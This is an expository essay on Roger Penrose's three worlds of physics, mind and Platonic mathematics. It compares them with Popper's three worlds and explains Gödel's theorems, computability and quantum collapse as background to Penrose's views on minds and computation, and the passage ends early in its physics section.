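# Roger Penrose's three worlds of physics, mind and Platonic mathematics

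## Popper's three worlds and the ideas the argument needs

Roger Penrose (born 1931) is a British mathematical physicist at the University of Oxford. He won half of the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for showing that black holes follow from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, according to the Nobel Prize's page *Roger Penrose*. In books for general readers, from 1989 onwards, he has also argued that reality consists of a physical world, a world of conscious minds, and a Platonic world of mathematical truths, which exist outside space and time whether or not anyone knows them. Penrose thinks that each world rests on another in a way nobody yet understands. He also claims that no computer program could reproduce what people do when they understand mathematics. His main evidence is a pair of theorems on the limits of proof that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

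Nearly all of this is disputed. Philosophers disagree about whether mathematical truths need a world of their own. They disagree less about Penrose's argument from logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* reports a "wide consensus" that arguments of this type fail. The usual reason is that Gödel's result depends on the assumption that the axioms never lead to a contradiction, and people cannot always tell whether that assumption holds. Penrose has replied to such criticism. His account of how a brain could do what a computer cannot also relies on a change to quantum theory that most physicists have not accepted.

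### Popper's scheme

The idea that reality has three parts was familiar before Penrose took it up, mainly through the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, an address of 1967, Popper spoke of a first, a second and a third world. By the time of *Three Worlds*, his 1978 Tanner Lecture at the University of Michigan, he was calling them Worlds 1, 2 and 3. World 1 contains physical things such as stones, stars, plants, animals and radiation. World 2 is the mental world of pains, pleasures, decisions and perceptions. World 3 contains the products of human minds, including languages, myths, scientific theories, symphonies, and even aeroplanes and airports.

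Many things belong to more than one world. Michelangelo's *Dying Slave* is a block of marble and also a work of Michelangelo's mind. A Bible on a shelf is a World 1 object, but the text it shares with editions of different sizes and weights is a single World 3 object. Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is embodied in scores, recordings, performances and the memories of musicians, but Popper did not identify it with any of them.

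Popper expected two sorts of opponent. A materialist will say that the scores, the discs and the traces in people's brains exist, and that "the symphony" is a convenient way of talking about them. A dualist, who accepts minds as well as bodies, will add the experience of listening but nothing further. To answer them, Popper wanted a test of reality that materialists already used. He suggested that people first apply the word "real" to things they can handle. Materialists then extend it to very large and very small things, and to magnetic fields and X-rays, because these act on ordinary bodies. By this test, anything that can affect physical things, directly or indirectly, is real. Scientific theories pass because they have helped people change the physical world far more than tools such as screwdrivers have.

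Popper considered the dualist's objection that the thinking of Einstein and other physicists explains the atom bomb, so there is no need to bring in a theory as well. He answered by separating the act of thinking, which happens in one head at one time, from the content of the thought, which different people can share and a translator tries to preserve. The content of special relativity went beyond anything Einstein thought in 1905. He was surprised to find, shortly after his first paper, that E = mc² followed from it, and the theory may have other consequences that nobody will ever work out. Contents can also stand in logical relations that events in brains cannot, as when one theory contradicts another.

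This seems to me a good argument that contents are distinct from acts of thinking. It is a weaker argument that contents cause anything, because on Popper's own account World 3 affects World 1 only through World 2, when somebody understands a theory. The dualist can therefore insist that the mind does all the causing and that the "content" merely specifies which thought it was. Popper held that understanding a theory is itself an effect of the theory, and he compared a theory to a man sitting for his portrait, who does very little but still influences the painter. Because he thought that theories act on minds and minds act on bodies, he also accepted that physical events do not have physical causes alone. He admitted that materialists find this "particularly hard to swallow".

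The two thought experiments in the 1967 address are meant to make the independence of World 3 vivid. In one, a catastrophe destroys all machines and tools, along with everybody's knowledge of how to make and use them, but the libraries and the capacity to learn from them survive. After much suffering, civilisation may get going again. In the other, the libraries are destroyed too, and Popper thought that civilisation would then not re-emerge for many millennia. The difference is supposed to show what World 3 contributes. It does show that knowledge can outlast every person who has it. But a materialist can accept this, because the libraries are also paper and ink, so the two cases differ physically as well. The experiments count against philosophers who think of knowledge purely as a state of mind, whom Popper said he hoped to provoke.

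### Numbers, and what nobody put into them

Popper's strongest example is arithmetic. He said that counting is a human invention and that children learn it as a skill, in which one can always construct the next number. Here he sided with the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that mathematics was a construction of the mind, against Leopold Kronecker, who had credited the whole numbers to God. The sequence of numbers never ends, so no physical object embodies all of it. This makes it harder for a materialist to argue, as with the symphony, that there is nothing beyond the physical embodiments.

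Once people have invented the sequence of natural numbers, they can discover facts about it. Every number is odd or even. Some numbers greater than one, such as 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, are prime, meaning that they have no divisors except themselves and one. Primes become rarer as the numbers grow, but Euclid proved that they never run out. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so its own prime factors must be missing from the list. With 2, 3 and 5 the result is 31, which is a new prime. Popper called such a fact an "unintended and unavoidable consequence of our creation". He mentioned Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, as an example of a question that people had raised by inventing numbers but could not settle by inventing anything.

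World 3 is in this sense man-made yet partly independent of its makers. Popper compared it to a jungle path, which animals wear by pushing through to water. They don't mean to make a path, but once it exists it offers possibilities that none of them had in mind. The independence is only partial because people respond to the problems they find by constructing new things, which bring new problems. Unlike Plato's world of ideal forms, which was divine, unchanging and free of error, Popper's World 3 changes all the time and contains false theories, refutations and unsolved problems along with truths.

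It is unclear how independent Popper's partly independent World 3 is. Popper said that there are theories and arguments "in themselves" that no human being has produced or ever will. He gave the example of a book of logarithms, computed and printed by a machine, whose entries contain objective knowledge even if nobody ever reads them. In his notes *Objective Knowledge*, the mathematician Ulf Persson (2012) asked whether all knowledge would then already exist in a library of every possible combination of letters. If the unread and even the unwritten belong to World 3, the phrase "products of the human mind" covers less of it than Popper's examples suggest. One can answer that people made the number sequence and the rest follows from it. But the rest would also follow for any other creatures who learned to count, which makes it tempting to think that mathematics owes nothing to its discoverers.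 Popper felt this temptation too, and allowed that the human origin of mathematics can go together with "a kind of Platonism".

Popper said that his third world most closely resembled that of the German logician Gottlob Frege. In *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), Frege (1918) argued for a third realm beside outer things and inner ideas. It contains thoughts in the sense of contents, such as what the Pythagorean theorem expresses. Like ideas, these thoughts cannot be perceived by the senses, but they do not need anyone to have them, just as trees and houses do not. In 1978 Popper added that Heinrich Gomperz had drawn a similar distinction ten years before Frege's essay. Frege did not make very clear how a person grasps a thought that belongs neither to the senses nor to the mind. Rousse (2015), in *Demythologizing the Third Realm*, proposes that people do so through language, which would bring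 Frege closer to Popper, for whom World 3 begins with human language. Penrose also has to explain how minds grasp mathematics.

In 1978 Popper answered the question of whether computers can think with "an emphatic 'No'", and he was only a little more hesitant about future machines. He accepted that computers can work out the consequences of a theory, but only because people have built and programmed them. He doubted that machines would become conscious for a biological reason. Consciousness has a function in animals that have to steer themselves through the world, so he thought conscious machines would probably have to wait for artificial life. This argument doesn't depend on logic or the limits of calculation, so Popper and Penrose reach similar conclusions about machines for unrelated reasons. Understanding Penrose's argument requires some ideas from logic and one from physics.

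### Algorithms, and a question that none can answer

An algorithm is a list of instructions so explicit that following them takes no judgement. The schoolroom method for adding two long numbers, column by column, is an example. In 1936 Alan Turing made this notion exact by describing an idealised machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules specifies what to print, which way to move and which state to enter next.

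The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that adds. A row of n + 1 ones stands for the number n, so 3 is four ones and 4 is five ones, with a zero between the two rows. The machine erases the first one, runs right until it meets the zero, changes the zero to a one, runs back to the left end and erases another one. This leaves eight ones, which stand for 7. The machine needs only six rules, and longer tables of rules can do more complicated work. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that anything computable by a step-by-step method is computable by some Turing machine. The idealised machine has unlimited tape and time, so no actual computer can compute anything that a Turing machine can't.

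Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which takes the table of another machine as data and imitates it. Programs can therefore operate on programs. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, check whether each is the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one that is not. It would stop if Goldbach's conjecture is false and run for ever if the conjecture is true. Watching it run for a year without stopping would not prove the conjecture. A general method for predicting whether programs stop would answer questions like this, but no such method exists.

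Suppose a program H could always tell correctly whether any given program stops on any given input. One could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop, and if H answers no, D stops. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have answered yes, in which case D loops. If D loops, H must have answered no, in which case D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. This is the modern form of the result, and Wikipedia's *Halting problem* traces that name to Martin Davis. Turing's own machines were supposed to print digits forever, and he proved that no machine can sort those that succeed from those that get stuck. The result rules out a single method that works for all programs, but some individual cases are easy to decide. For example, anyone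 can see that a program whose only instruction is to stop will stop.

### Formal systems and Gödel's theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check any proposed proof line by line. A formal system for arithmetic might use S to mean "the next number after", so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Its axioms could include x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 then starts with S0 + S0. The second axiom turns this into S(S0 + 0), and the first turns that into SS0. The proof only replaces strings of symbols according to the rules, so nobody has to think about quantities.

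A formal system is consistent if no statement and its denial can both be derived in it. It is sound if everything that can be derived in it is true. A sound system must be consistent, because a statement and its denial cannot both be true, but a consistent system need not be sound. For example, a system with the single axiom 2 + 2 = 5 and no rules for deriving anything else is consistent but not sound.

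Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns any consistent formal system, call it F, that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. In the language of F there are statements that F can neither prove nor refute. Gödel's method was to give every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about what is provable in F become statements about numbers, which F itself can express. He then constructed a sentence G for which the following equivalence is provable in F:

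G ↔ there is no proof in F of the sentence with G's code number.

Suppose that F had a proof of G. That proof would have a code number, and F could verify by calculation that it codes a proof of G. But F would also prove, by the equivalence, that there is no such proof, so F would be inconsistent. Hence, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G. Showing that F cannot refute G requires a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, but in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

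G is true if F is consistent, because if G were false, some number would code a proof of G, and there is no such number. This argument establishes G only on the assumption of consistency. If F contains a little more arithmetic than the first theorem requires, the same reasoning can be carried out within F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

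Gödel's theorems concern only what is provable in a particular system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, though people often take them to show that some truths are beyond all proof. Adding G to F as a new axiom gives G a one-line proof, although the enlarged system has an unprovable Gödel sentence of its own. The second theorem also allows consistency to be proved by other means. Gerhard Gentzen did this in 1936 for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, using a principle that those axioms do not yield. Adding the denial of G to F instead gives a system that is consistent, because F could not prove G, but has a false axiom. This case is less artificial than 2 + 2 = 5, since no derivation within the system would ever produce a contradiction. Critics of Penrose have emphasized the difference between a system never producing a contradiction and everything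 it proves being true.

### Mathematical Platonism

Gödel believed that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone thinks of them, although he did not claim that his theorems alone proved it. This view is now called mathematical Platonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2009) defines it as the view that mathematical objects exist, that they are abstract, meaning that they have no place or time and cause nothing, and that they are independent of intelligent beings and their language, thought and practices. For a Platonist, the statement that there are prime numbers between 10 and 20 is true because of 11, 13, 17 and 19, which would be prime even if there had never been any people. The leading argument for Platonism, which goes back to Frege, is that such a statement could not be true unless its number words stood for objects, and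 few people would deny that it is true.

A nominalist can resist this argument by holding that the sentence is true but that its truth does not require numbers to exist. An intuitionist such as Brouwer accepts numbers but holds that mathematicians create them. Popper is somewhere between Brouwer and the Platonist, because he thinks people create numbers but that the facts about them do not depend on anybody's wishes. He also disagrees with the Platonist about causes. His whole case for the reality of World 3 was that theories have effects, if only through minds, whereas Platonic objects have none and would apparently fail his test. This lack of effects also makes mathematical knowledge difficult for the Platonist to explain. If people made the numbers, it is easy enough to explain how they know something about them, but it is much harder to say how a brain could learn anything from objects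 that have no effects. Older versions of Platonism credit the mind with direct insight into the mathematical realm, as Penrose does, though many present-day Platonists do not.

### Superposition and collapse

The remaining idea comes from quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms. An electron has a property called spin which, measured along a vertical axis, always comes out either up or down. Before the measurement the electron can be in a superposition, a combination of the two, written a·up + b·down, where a and b are numbers whose squared sizes add up to one. If nothing disturbs it, the superposition changes smoothly and predictably according to the Schrödinger equation. A measurement gives a single result, and the theory supplies only the probabilities, which are the squared sizes of a and b. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, the result is up 36 per cent of the time and down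 64 per cent. After the measurement the superposition is gone, and physicists say it has collapsed.

So quantum theory has two rules for how things change, and it does not make clear when one replaces the other. A detector is made of atoms, and if the Schrödinger equation applied to it too, it should end up in a superposition of showing "up" and "down". Nobody has seen a detector do that. This is the measurement problem, and the review *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) still treats parts of it as unresolved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* sets out the main responses. In the many-worlds interpretation, both results occur, on separate branches of reality. In hidden-variable theories, the quantum state leaves something out, and the missing part fixes the result. In spontaneous collapse theories, the quantum state is the full description,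 and collapse is a physical event that happens whether or not anyone is measuring.

Penrose is in the last camp and thinks gravity causes collapse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collapse Theories*, members of this camp accept that the standard equation has to change. A changed equation leads to slightly different predictions, so an experiment could in principle show who is right, unlike in the dispute over whether numbers exist.

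## Penrose's version of the three worlds

Penrose presented his three worlds in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), a book about why he thinks minds are not computers. He returned to them ten years later in *The Road to Reality*, a guide to the mathematics of physics. Both books contain a drawing of the worlds and the links between them, and he has also explained these ideas in interviews.

### The drawing

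In *The Road to Reality*, Penrose (2004) draws three spheres at the corners of a triangle. The Platonic world of mathematical truths is at the top, the physical world at the lower right and the mental world at the lower left. A cone leads clockwise from each sphere to the next, starting from a small patch of one and widening until it takes in all of the next.

The narrow ends of the cones stand for facts that Penrose regards as obvious. Most matter has nothing to do with minds. He allows that a cat's brain may have mental qualities, but a rock need not. Much published pure mathematics has no known use in physics. And mathematics takes up only a small part of people's mental life, which he told the broadcaster Robert Lawrence Kuhn is true even of mathematicians (transcript in Reasonable Faith's *Roger Penrose Interview, Part 2*, 2016).

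Each cone also marks one of Penrose's three mysteries. The first is why mathematical laws fit the physical world so precisely, and why the successful theories use such subtle and beautiful mathematics. The second is how suitably organised matter, such as a healthy, wakeful brain, produces awareness. The third is how people perceive mathematical truth, which Penrose thinks is a mystery even for 0, 1, 2 and 3. A child gets the idea of these numbers from a few examples, perhaps on *Sesame Street*, although no formal system has axioms that fit only the whole numbers. Gödel's theorem gives one way to see this. Because a consistent system F cannot prove its Gödel sentence G, the axioms of F also fit some structure in which G is false. That structure cannot be the ordinary numbers, for which G is true.

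It is less clear that the child has done anything a computer could not. A child shows its understanding by counting correctly and answering questions, and it can do so only finitely many times. We cannot tell from this behaviour whether the child has ruled out the strange structures that the axioms fail to exclude.

### Three prejudices

The wide ends of the cones are more contentious, and Penrose calls the beliefs behind them his prejudices. One is that mathematical laws govern everything in the physical world, including what people do. These laws may leave room for chance, as long as the probabilities follow strict rules. He holds this belief because he can't see where anyone would draw a line between the physical actions that obey mathematics and those that don't. The idea makes him somewhat uneasy, but he says he can live with it. He would rather that something in Plato's world controlled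 his actions than greed, aggression or the pursuit of pleasure. This is a matter of taste, and the alternatives are compatible, since a greedy act could obey the equations as well as a generous one. His point about drawing a line is stronger, because brains are made of the same kinds of atoms as everything else.

Another prejudice is that every mind has a physical basis. Penrose says there is no reasonable scientific evidence of minds without one, but he grants that nobody can be completely sure and that religious people may appeal to a different kind of evidence. In the 1997 book *The Large, the Small and the Human Mind* (reviewed by Plotnitsky (1997) in *Penrose's Triangles*), he said more bluntly that there are no mental objects "floating around out there" without a physical basis.

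He also believes that no mathematical truth is in principle beyond reason. Sums too long for anyone to finish do not count against this belief, because only time and stamina are lacking. A Platonist can reject this prejudice, but Penrose points out in an endnote that people who think mathematics exists only in the mind have to accept it, because for them a statement becomes true when somebody perceives a proof of it.

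For readers who do not share these beliefs, Penrose redraws the diagram so that the cones need not cover everything. This allows for physical events outside mathematical law, minds with no physical basis, and truths that reason cannot reach. He prefers the original because the looser version adds mysteries without removing the old ones. If mathematical laws governed almost everything, for example, it would still be puzzling that they governed so much, and the exceptions would need explaining too.

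### How paradoxical the circle is

In the original drawing, each world seems to encompass the next, in a circle. Penrose says he drew it this way on purpose, to illustrate a paradox. He had in mind the impossible triangle that now bears his name, a picture of three solid beams that look properly joined at every corner but could not form a real object. At the end of the 1997 book, he observed that the impossibility belongs to the figure as a whole, not to any particular place in it. He added that cohomology, a branch of mathematics that deals with such failures of parts to fit together, can measure how impossible the figure is.

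Whether the three worlds are impossible in the same way depends on what "encompass" means. If it means "contain", the physical world is inside a small part of mathematics, the mental world is inside a small part of the physical world, and mathematics is inside a small part of the mental world. Mathematics would then be a small part of itself, which is absurd. But Penrose uses the same kind of cone for three different relations. Some mathematics *governs* all physical things, some physical things *give rise to* all minds, and some mental activity *can grasp* all mathematics. These statements don't contradict each other. A country's laws, schools and lawyers can form a similar circle without any mystery, since a few of the laws may regulate all the schools, a few of the schools may train all the lawyers, and a few of the lawyers may be able to explain any of the laws.

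A circle of dependence would be more worrying. If minds could not exist without matter, matter without mathematics, and mathematics without minds, it would be hard to see how anything could exist. Penrose's scheme avoids this because minds only discover mathematics, which would exist without them.

Penrose's three prejudices conflict with the further assumption that the laws of physics are computable. Suppose that a Turing machine could work out what any physical system will do. If every mind has a physical basis, the machine could imitate an idealised mathematician with unlimited time and paper, and list every statement of arithmetic that this mathematician would ever establish. By Gödel's first theorem, such a list cannot contain all the truths of arithmetic without also containing falsehoods. So the mathematician would either make mistakes or never reach some truths, contrary to the belief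 that reason can reach them all. Someone who holds all three prejudices therefore has good reason to deny that the laws of physics are computable, as Penrose does.

Denying this is coherent, because a law can be mathematically exact without being computable. A universe could consist of a single lamp that is on during the nth second if the nth program in some fixed list would eventually stop, and off if that program would run for ever. This rule determines everything the lamp will ever do, but a computer that could always predict the lamp would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. In a passage from *Shadows of the Mind* collected in Goodreads' *Shadows of the Mind Quotes*, Penrose writes that some model universes are completely deterministic and have clear-cut rules, yet are "impossible to simulate computationally".

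### One world or three

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose says that there are no doubt "not really three worlds but one", whose true nature people do not yet glimpse. In *The Road to Reality* he similarly writes that the worlds may merely reflect aspects of a deeper truth. He told Kuhn that the picture was not necessarily the ultimate one, and that people might come to understand the links better. So the drawing is a way of setting out problems rather than a finished theory of what exists.

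Penrose has tended to put the mathematical world first. His 1994 book calls the world of perfect forms "primary" and the other two its shadows. In *Space-time and Cosmology* (Penrose, 1995), a lecture given at Cambridge, he contrasts the view that mathematical concepts are idealisations of physical objects, so that mathematics emerges from the physical world, with the view that the physical world emerges from timeless mathematics. He prefers the second. By 2022 he was more guarded. In another conversation with Kuhn, excerpted in Mind Matters' *Nobelist Roger Penrose Talks About His Impossible Triangle* (2023), he said that he had been "slightly talked into" calling mathematics more fundamental, and that he did not want to say any of the worlds was more real than another. He called the mental world "in a sense" a concession to people who think that everything is mental.

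Penrose put mathematics at the top because, he argued, it "has to be there". He said one can imagine that there was no physical world, or no consciousness, but to say that mathematics isn't there is "almost a contradiction". Grygiel (2018), in *On the adequacy of qualifying Roger Penrose as a complex Pythagorean*, quotes a stronger version from *The Road to Reality*, in which mathematics is a necessity "virtually conjuring its very self into existence through logic alone".

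How convincing this is depends on what "there" means. Penrose says that the existence of the Platonic world means "just the objectivity of mathematical truth", a standard that does not depend on anybody's opinion or culture. Understood like this, the claim is plausible, because it is hard to describe a situation, even an empty one, in which 7 would not be prime. But a nominalist could agree that this truth is necessary and still deny that 7 exists as an object. And if the Platonic world is only the objectivity of certain truths, it is hard to see how a physical world could emerge from it or be its shadow. Although the modest meaning supports the necessity of mathematics, Penrose needs a stronger one to make mathematics the source of everything else.

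Penrose does not go as far as saying that the physical world is made of mathematics. Grygiel, a philosopher in Kraków, cites Penrose's admission that he "might baulk" at identifying the two, and concludes that for Penrose mathematics supplies the patterns that nature follows, not the material. In the 1995 lecture, Penrose said that the deeper physicists look, the more the physical world "almost evaporates", until only mathematics is left. Grygiel also raises the question of what remains if the world only *almost* evaporates, which Penrose does not answer.

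### The comparison with Popper

Popper's scheme also has physical and mental worlds that match Penrose's fairly well, but the remaining world differs. Penrose names Plato but not Popper in the pages of *The Road to Reality* that introduce the three worlds. When Kuhn asked him in 2022 where the picture came from, he answered, "Gosh, I don't know", and then mentioned only the impossible triangle. He may well have known of Popper's scheme, but these passages don't show that he took anything from it.

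Popper's World 3 contains theories, myths, symphonies and airports, whereas Penrose's Platonic world contains mathematical truths and notions such as the number 7 and the rule for multiplying whole numbers. Penrose is willing to admit Plato's other ideals, the Good and the Beautiful, but sets them aside because the objectivity of mathematics seems much clearer to him. The Fifth Symphony, as Beethoven's work, has no obvious place in this world. It could be included as a pattern of notes, and so as a mathematical structure, but then every unwritten symphony would belong there equally.

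Popper and Penrose agree that there are infinitely many primes regardless of what anyone thinks. But Popper thought people invented the numbers themselves, while Penrose thinks people discovered them. Popper's World 3 therefore has a history, which began with human language, whereas Penrose's Platonic world cannot change.

World 3 also includes mistakes. A refuted theory is as much a product of the mind as a true one, and Popper included both because people make progress by criticising theories. Penrose's Platonic world includes only what is objectively true. His test case is the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, no two of which share a member, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the axiom can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory. Penrose says that if reasoning can still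 settle the matter, then either the axiom or its denial belongs to the Platonic world. If it is only a matter of choice, neither belongs there, although the world would still contain facts about what follows from the axiom. He is somewhat inclined to doubt the axiom.

Newton's theory of gravity would have a place in both Popper's and Penrose's schemes. For Popper it is a World 3 object because Newton thought of it, and it remains one even though Einstein's theory has replaced it. For Penrose, if the mathematical models that scientists use exist anywhere, they exist in the Platonic world. Newton's theory is as good as ever as mathematics, and its only fault is that the physical world does not follow it exactly. Penrose can therefore treat an error in physics as a mismatch between the physical world and the Platonic one, which keeps falsehood out of the Platonic one.

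The two schemes differ most in how the worlds affect one another. For Popper, a theory can change the physical world only if someone understands it and acts. In Penrose's drawing, a cone runs directly from mathematics to the physical world, so mathematics governed the planets before there were any minds. Influence also runs both ways in Popper's scheme, because people alter World 3 by adding to it, but nothing anyone does can alter Penrose's Platonic world. Penrose also draws no cone from the mental world to the physical one. Popper thought that minds act on bodies, and Penrose's belief that mathematical laws govern all physical action leaves much less room for this. Popper might have been more comfortable with the looser diagram.

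Popper's version has an advantage here, because it is fairly clear how a theory could have effects through a person who believes it. It is much less clear what it means for mathematics to "govern" a planet if mathematical objects are outside space and time and cause nothing. Penrose counts this among his mysteries and admits that he doesn't know. But he can explain why the mathematics that people find should fit a world that existed long before them, which Popper's scheme leaves out.

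### Three physicists and three arrows

Piet Hut, Mark Alford and Max Tegmark (2005) use Penrose's triangle to set out their disagreements in *On Math, Matter and Mind*. They redraw it with plain arrows from mathematics to matter, from matter to mind and from mind to mathematics, and then consider which arrows to remove. They label their positions with terms from religion. Tegmark, the "fundamentalist", thinks the present framework of physics can eventually cover all of reality. Hut, the "mystic", expects that only a future science unlike today's will do so. Alford, the "secular" scientist, thinks no framework ever will.

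Tegmark removes the arrow from mind to mathematics. He compares mathematics to a city whose street map is already "out there". Explorers may miss some of the back alleys, but any intelligent being, on any planet, will come across the main squares. Hut and colleagues take the arrow to mean that mathematics is a *product* of the mind, whereas Penrose uses his cone to show that minds can *grasp* mathematics. So Tegmark agrees with Penrose in removing the arrow.

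Unlike Penrose, Tegmark holds that the physical world is itself a mathematical structure. To explain how a timeless structure could look like a changing world, he imagines a bird that sees all of space and time at once. To the bird, a steadily moving particle is a straight strand of spaghetti, and two particles orbiting each other are two strands twisted together. A frog living inside the structure, itself a thick bundle of pasta, sees things move. Tegmark argues that if a structure describes the world completely, there is no meaningful difference between the two, because any extra properties that made the world non-mathematical would have no observable effects. Hut replies that this is a category mistake, because a particular chair exists in a way that triangles do not. Tegmark answers that the single structure is the entire universe, and the chair is part of it. This accounts for particular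 chairs, but it does not explain why this structure should be a physical world when others seem to be only mathematics. To explain that, Tegmark makes the further, very bold assumption that all mathematical structures exist in the same sense.

Alford removes the arrow from mathematics to matter. He accepts that mathematics is spectacularly effective in physics, but not that it is therefore the ultimate substance of the universe. This objection applies more to Tegmark than to Penrose, who also declines to identify mathematics with the physical universe. Alford also makes a point that does affect Penrose, that physicists in five hundred years may use methods nobody today would recognise, and mathematicians may have extended their subject to include those methods simply because they work. The claim that the ultimate laws will be mathematical would then mean very little. Penrose is open to this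 criticism because he allows that the laws may involve "future mathematical notions" fundamentally different from today's equations. His claim still rules out events that follow no precise rule, not even one about probabilities, but it would be hard to show by experiment that no such rule existed.

Alford also questions the arrow from matter to mind. He says scientists may discover genes that make people shy, but this won't explain what "shy" means. He accepts the arrow from mind to mathematics. Tegmark and Hut are impressed by the feeling that mathematical facts are independent of them, but Alford points out that the grammar of one's native language feels just as inevitable. He also imagines aliens who test Fermat's last theorem (that no two whole-number nth powers add up to another when n is greater than 2) on millions of examples and declare it true. They might think their search was about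 as likely to have missed a counterexample as human mathematicians were to have overlooked an error in a proof.

The comparison with grammar shows that a feeling of inevitability is weak evidence, but it doesn't explain why grammars differ so much between peoples and arithmetic does not. The aliens have a different standard of proof, but they are asking the same question as human mathematicians, and one counterexample would refute both. Alford would have a better case if he could describe aliens who were right to say that the theorem was false.

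Hut doubts all three arrows, although he accepts them as records of correlations. Characters in a film seem to cause each other's actions, he says, when the real cause is in the projector. He also imagines a world that has no clocks because nothing in it happens at regular intervals. People there might have no concept of time, but it would be wrong to infer that clocks produce time. He thinks it equally hasty to infer from "no brains, no experience" that brains produce experience. Since physicists have unified electricity with magnetism and matter with energy, he expects a similar unification of matter, mind and mathematics. His diagram shows all three coming from a source marked with a question mark, which is close to Penrose's idea of one world behind the three. Alford objects that a source nobody can describe cannot help anyone to know anything, and the objection applies equally to Penrose's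 deeper reality.

Alford also invokes Gödel, arguing that Tegmark can't treat mathematics both as the study of formal systems and as something "out there", because no formal system captures all the truths of arithmetic. Tegmark responds by hypothesizing that only fully decidable structures exist physically, meaning structures in which some procedure can settle every question. He concedes that the mathematics physicists now use is not fully decidable. Penrose draws the opposite conclusion from Gödel and expects physics to contain something that no procedure can settle.

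### Four positions on computation and consciousness

In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose distinguishes four opinions about how consciousness is related to computation:

- A: Thinking is just computation, and carrying out the right computations is enough to produce awareness.
- B: The physical activity of the brain produces awareness. A computer could simulate this activity, but the simulation would not by itself produce awareness.
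- C: The physical activity of the brain produces awareness, and no computer could even simulate this activity properly.
- D: Science cannot explain awareness in physical, computational or any other terms.

Suppose a program were meant to imitate everything going on in a particular woman's brain. Supporters of A and B would both expect it to talk as she does, but A's supporters would expect it to be conscious and B's would expect it to feel nothing. Nobody could tell from the conversation which of them was right. A supporter of C thinks the program would eventually fail to say something she would have said. C is therefore more open to challenge, because the behaviour of computers can count against it.

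Penrose holds C. He does not accept that awareness appears once a system becomes complicated enough, and told Kuhn that one would have to know "what kind of physics produces mentality". He rejects D, which he describes as the view of the mystic. Gifford Lectures' *The Question of Physical Reality* summarises the book as arguing that science can explain consciousness but does not yet have the tools. Gödel's own opinion seems to have been nearer to D. In Penrose's account, Gödel assumed that the brain behaves computationally and concluded that the mind is something beyond the brain. Penrose believes that every mind has a physical basis, so he has to find the non-computable element in matter instead.

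Even if Penrose finds non-computable physics, he will need a further step to get from it to awareness. The universe with a single lamp is non-computable, and presumably it isn't conscious. Penrose connects non-computability to awareness by arguing that mathematical understanding is beyond computation and that understanding depends on awareness. A supporter of A or B could accept the second claim and deny the first, so Penrose's case depends heavily on the argument from Gödel.

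C also requires some physics that is not computable. In the 1995 lecture Penrose labelled the Schrödinger equation as computable, and the classical laws for large objects as computable with a question mark. He looks for the non-computable part in the transition from quantum to classical physics, where superpositions collapse. Plotnitsky quotes his admission that this is "quite a tall order", since the new physics would also have to affect how the brain works.

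## What physics and cosmology contribute

Penrose's search for non-computable physics starts with Einstein's theory of gravity and the Big Bang. He traced the argument from there to the brain in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He repeated the first half in the opening lecture of his 1995 Cambridge series, where he spoke of the physical world almost evaporating into mathematics. He began that lecture with a drawing of the Platonic world, and said that most of what he would say about physics rested on his view of it as the source of the physical world.

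Penrose takes the successes of physics as evidence that mathematics governs the world. He also hopes to find the physics of the mind in the gap left by its failures at the Big Bang and in quantum measurement.

### How closely the mathematics fits

In a summary of *The Emperor's New Mind* for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Penrose (1990) rates a handful of theories "SUPERB", including Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, relativity and quantum mechanics. He rates the Big Bang theory only "USEFUL". The main example in the 1995 lecture is general relativity, in which matter curves space-time and falling objects follow the straightest paths available rather than being pulled by a force.

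Early tests of general relativity found that Mercury's orbit swings round slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, that the Sun bends starlight, and that clocks run slower near the ground than at the top of a tower. Penrose admits that these effects were small and that other theories could produce them. He relies instead on PSR 1913+16, a pair of neutron stars whose discovery won Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor the 1993 Nobel Prize. A neutron star packs about the mass of the Sun into a ball a few kilometres across. One of the pair sends out a beam of radio waves that sweeps past the Earth as the star spins, and astronomers work out how the stars move from small variations in the timing of these pulses. According to general relativity, the stars should lose energy by giving off gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time, and their orbit should shrink. Twenty years of observations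 showed the orbit shrinking at the predicted rate. Penrose says the theory is therefore known to be correct to about one part in a hundred trillion.

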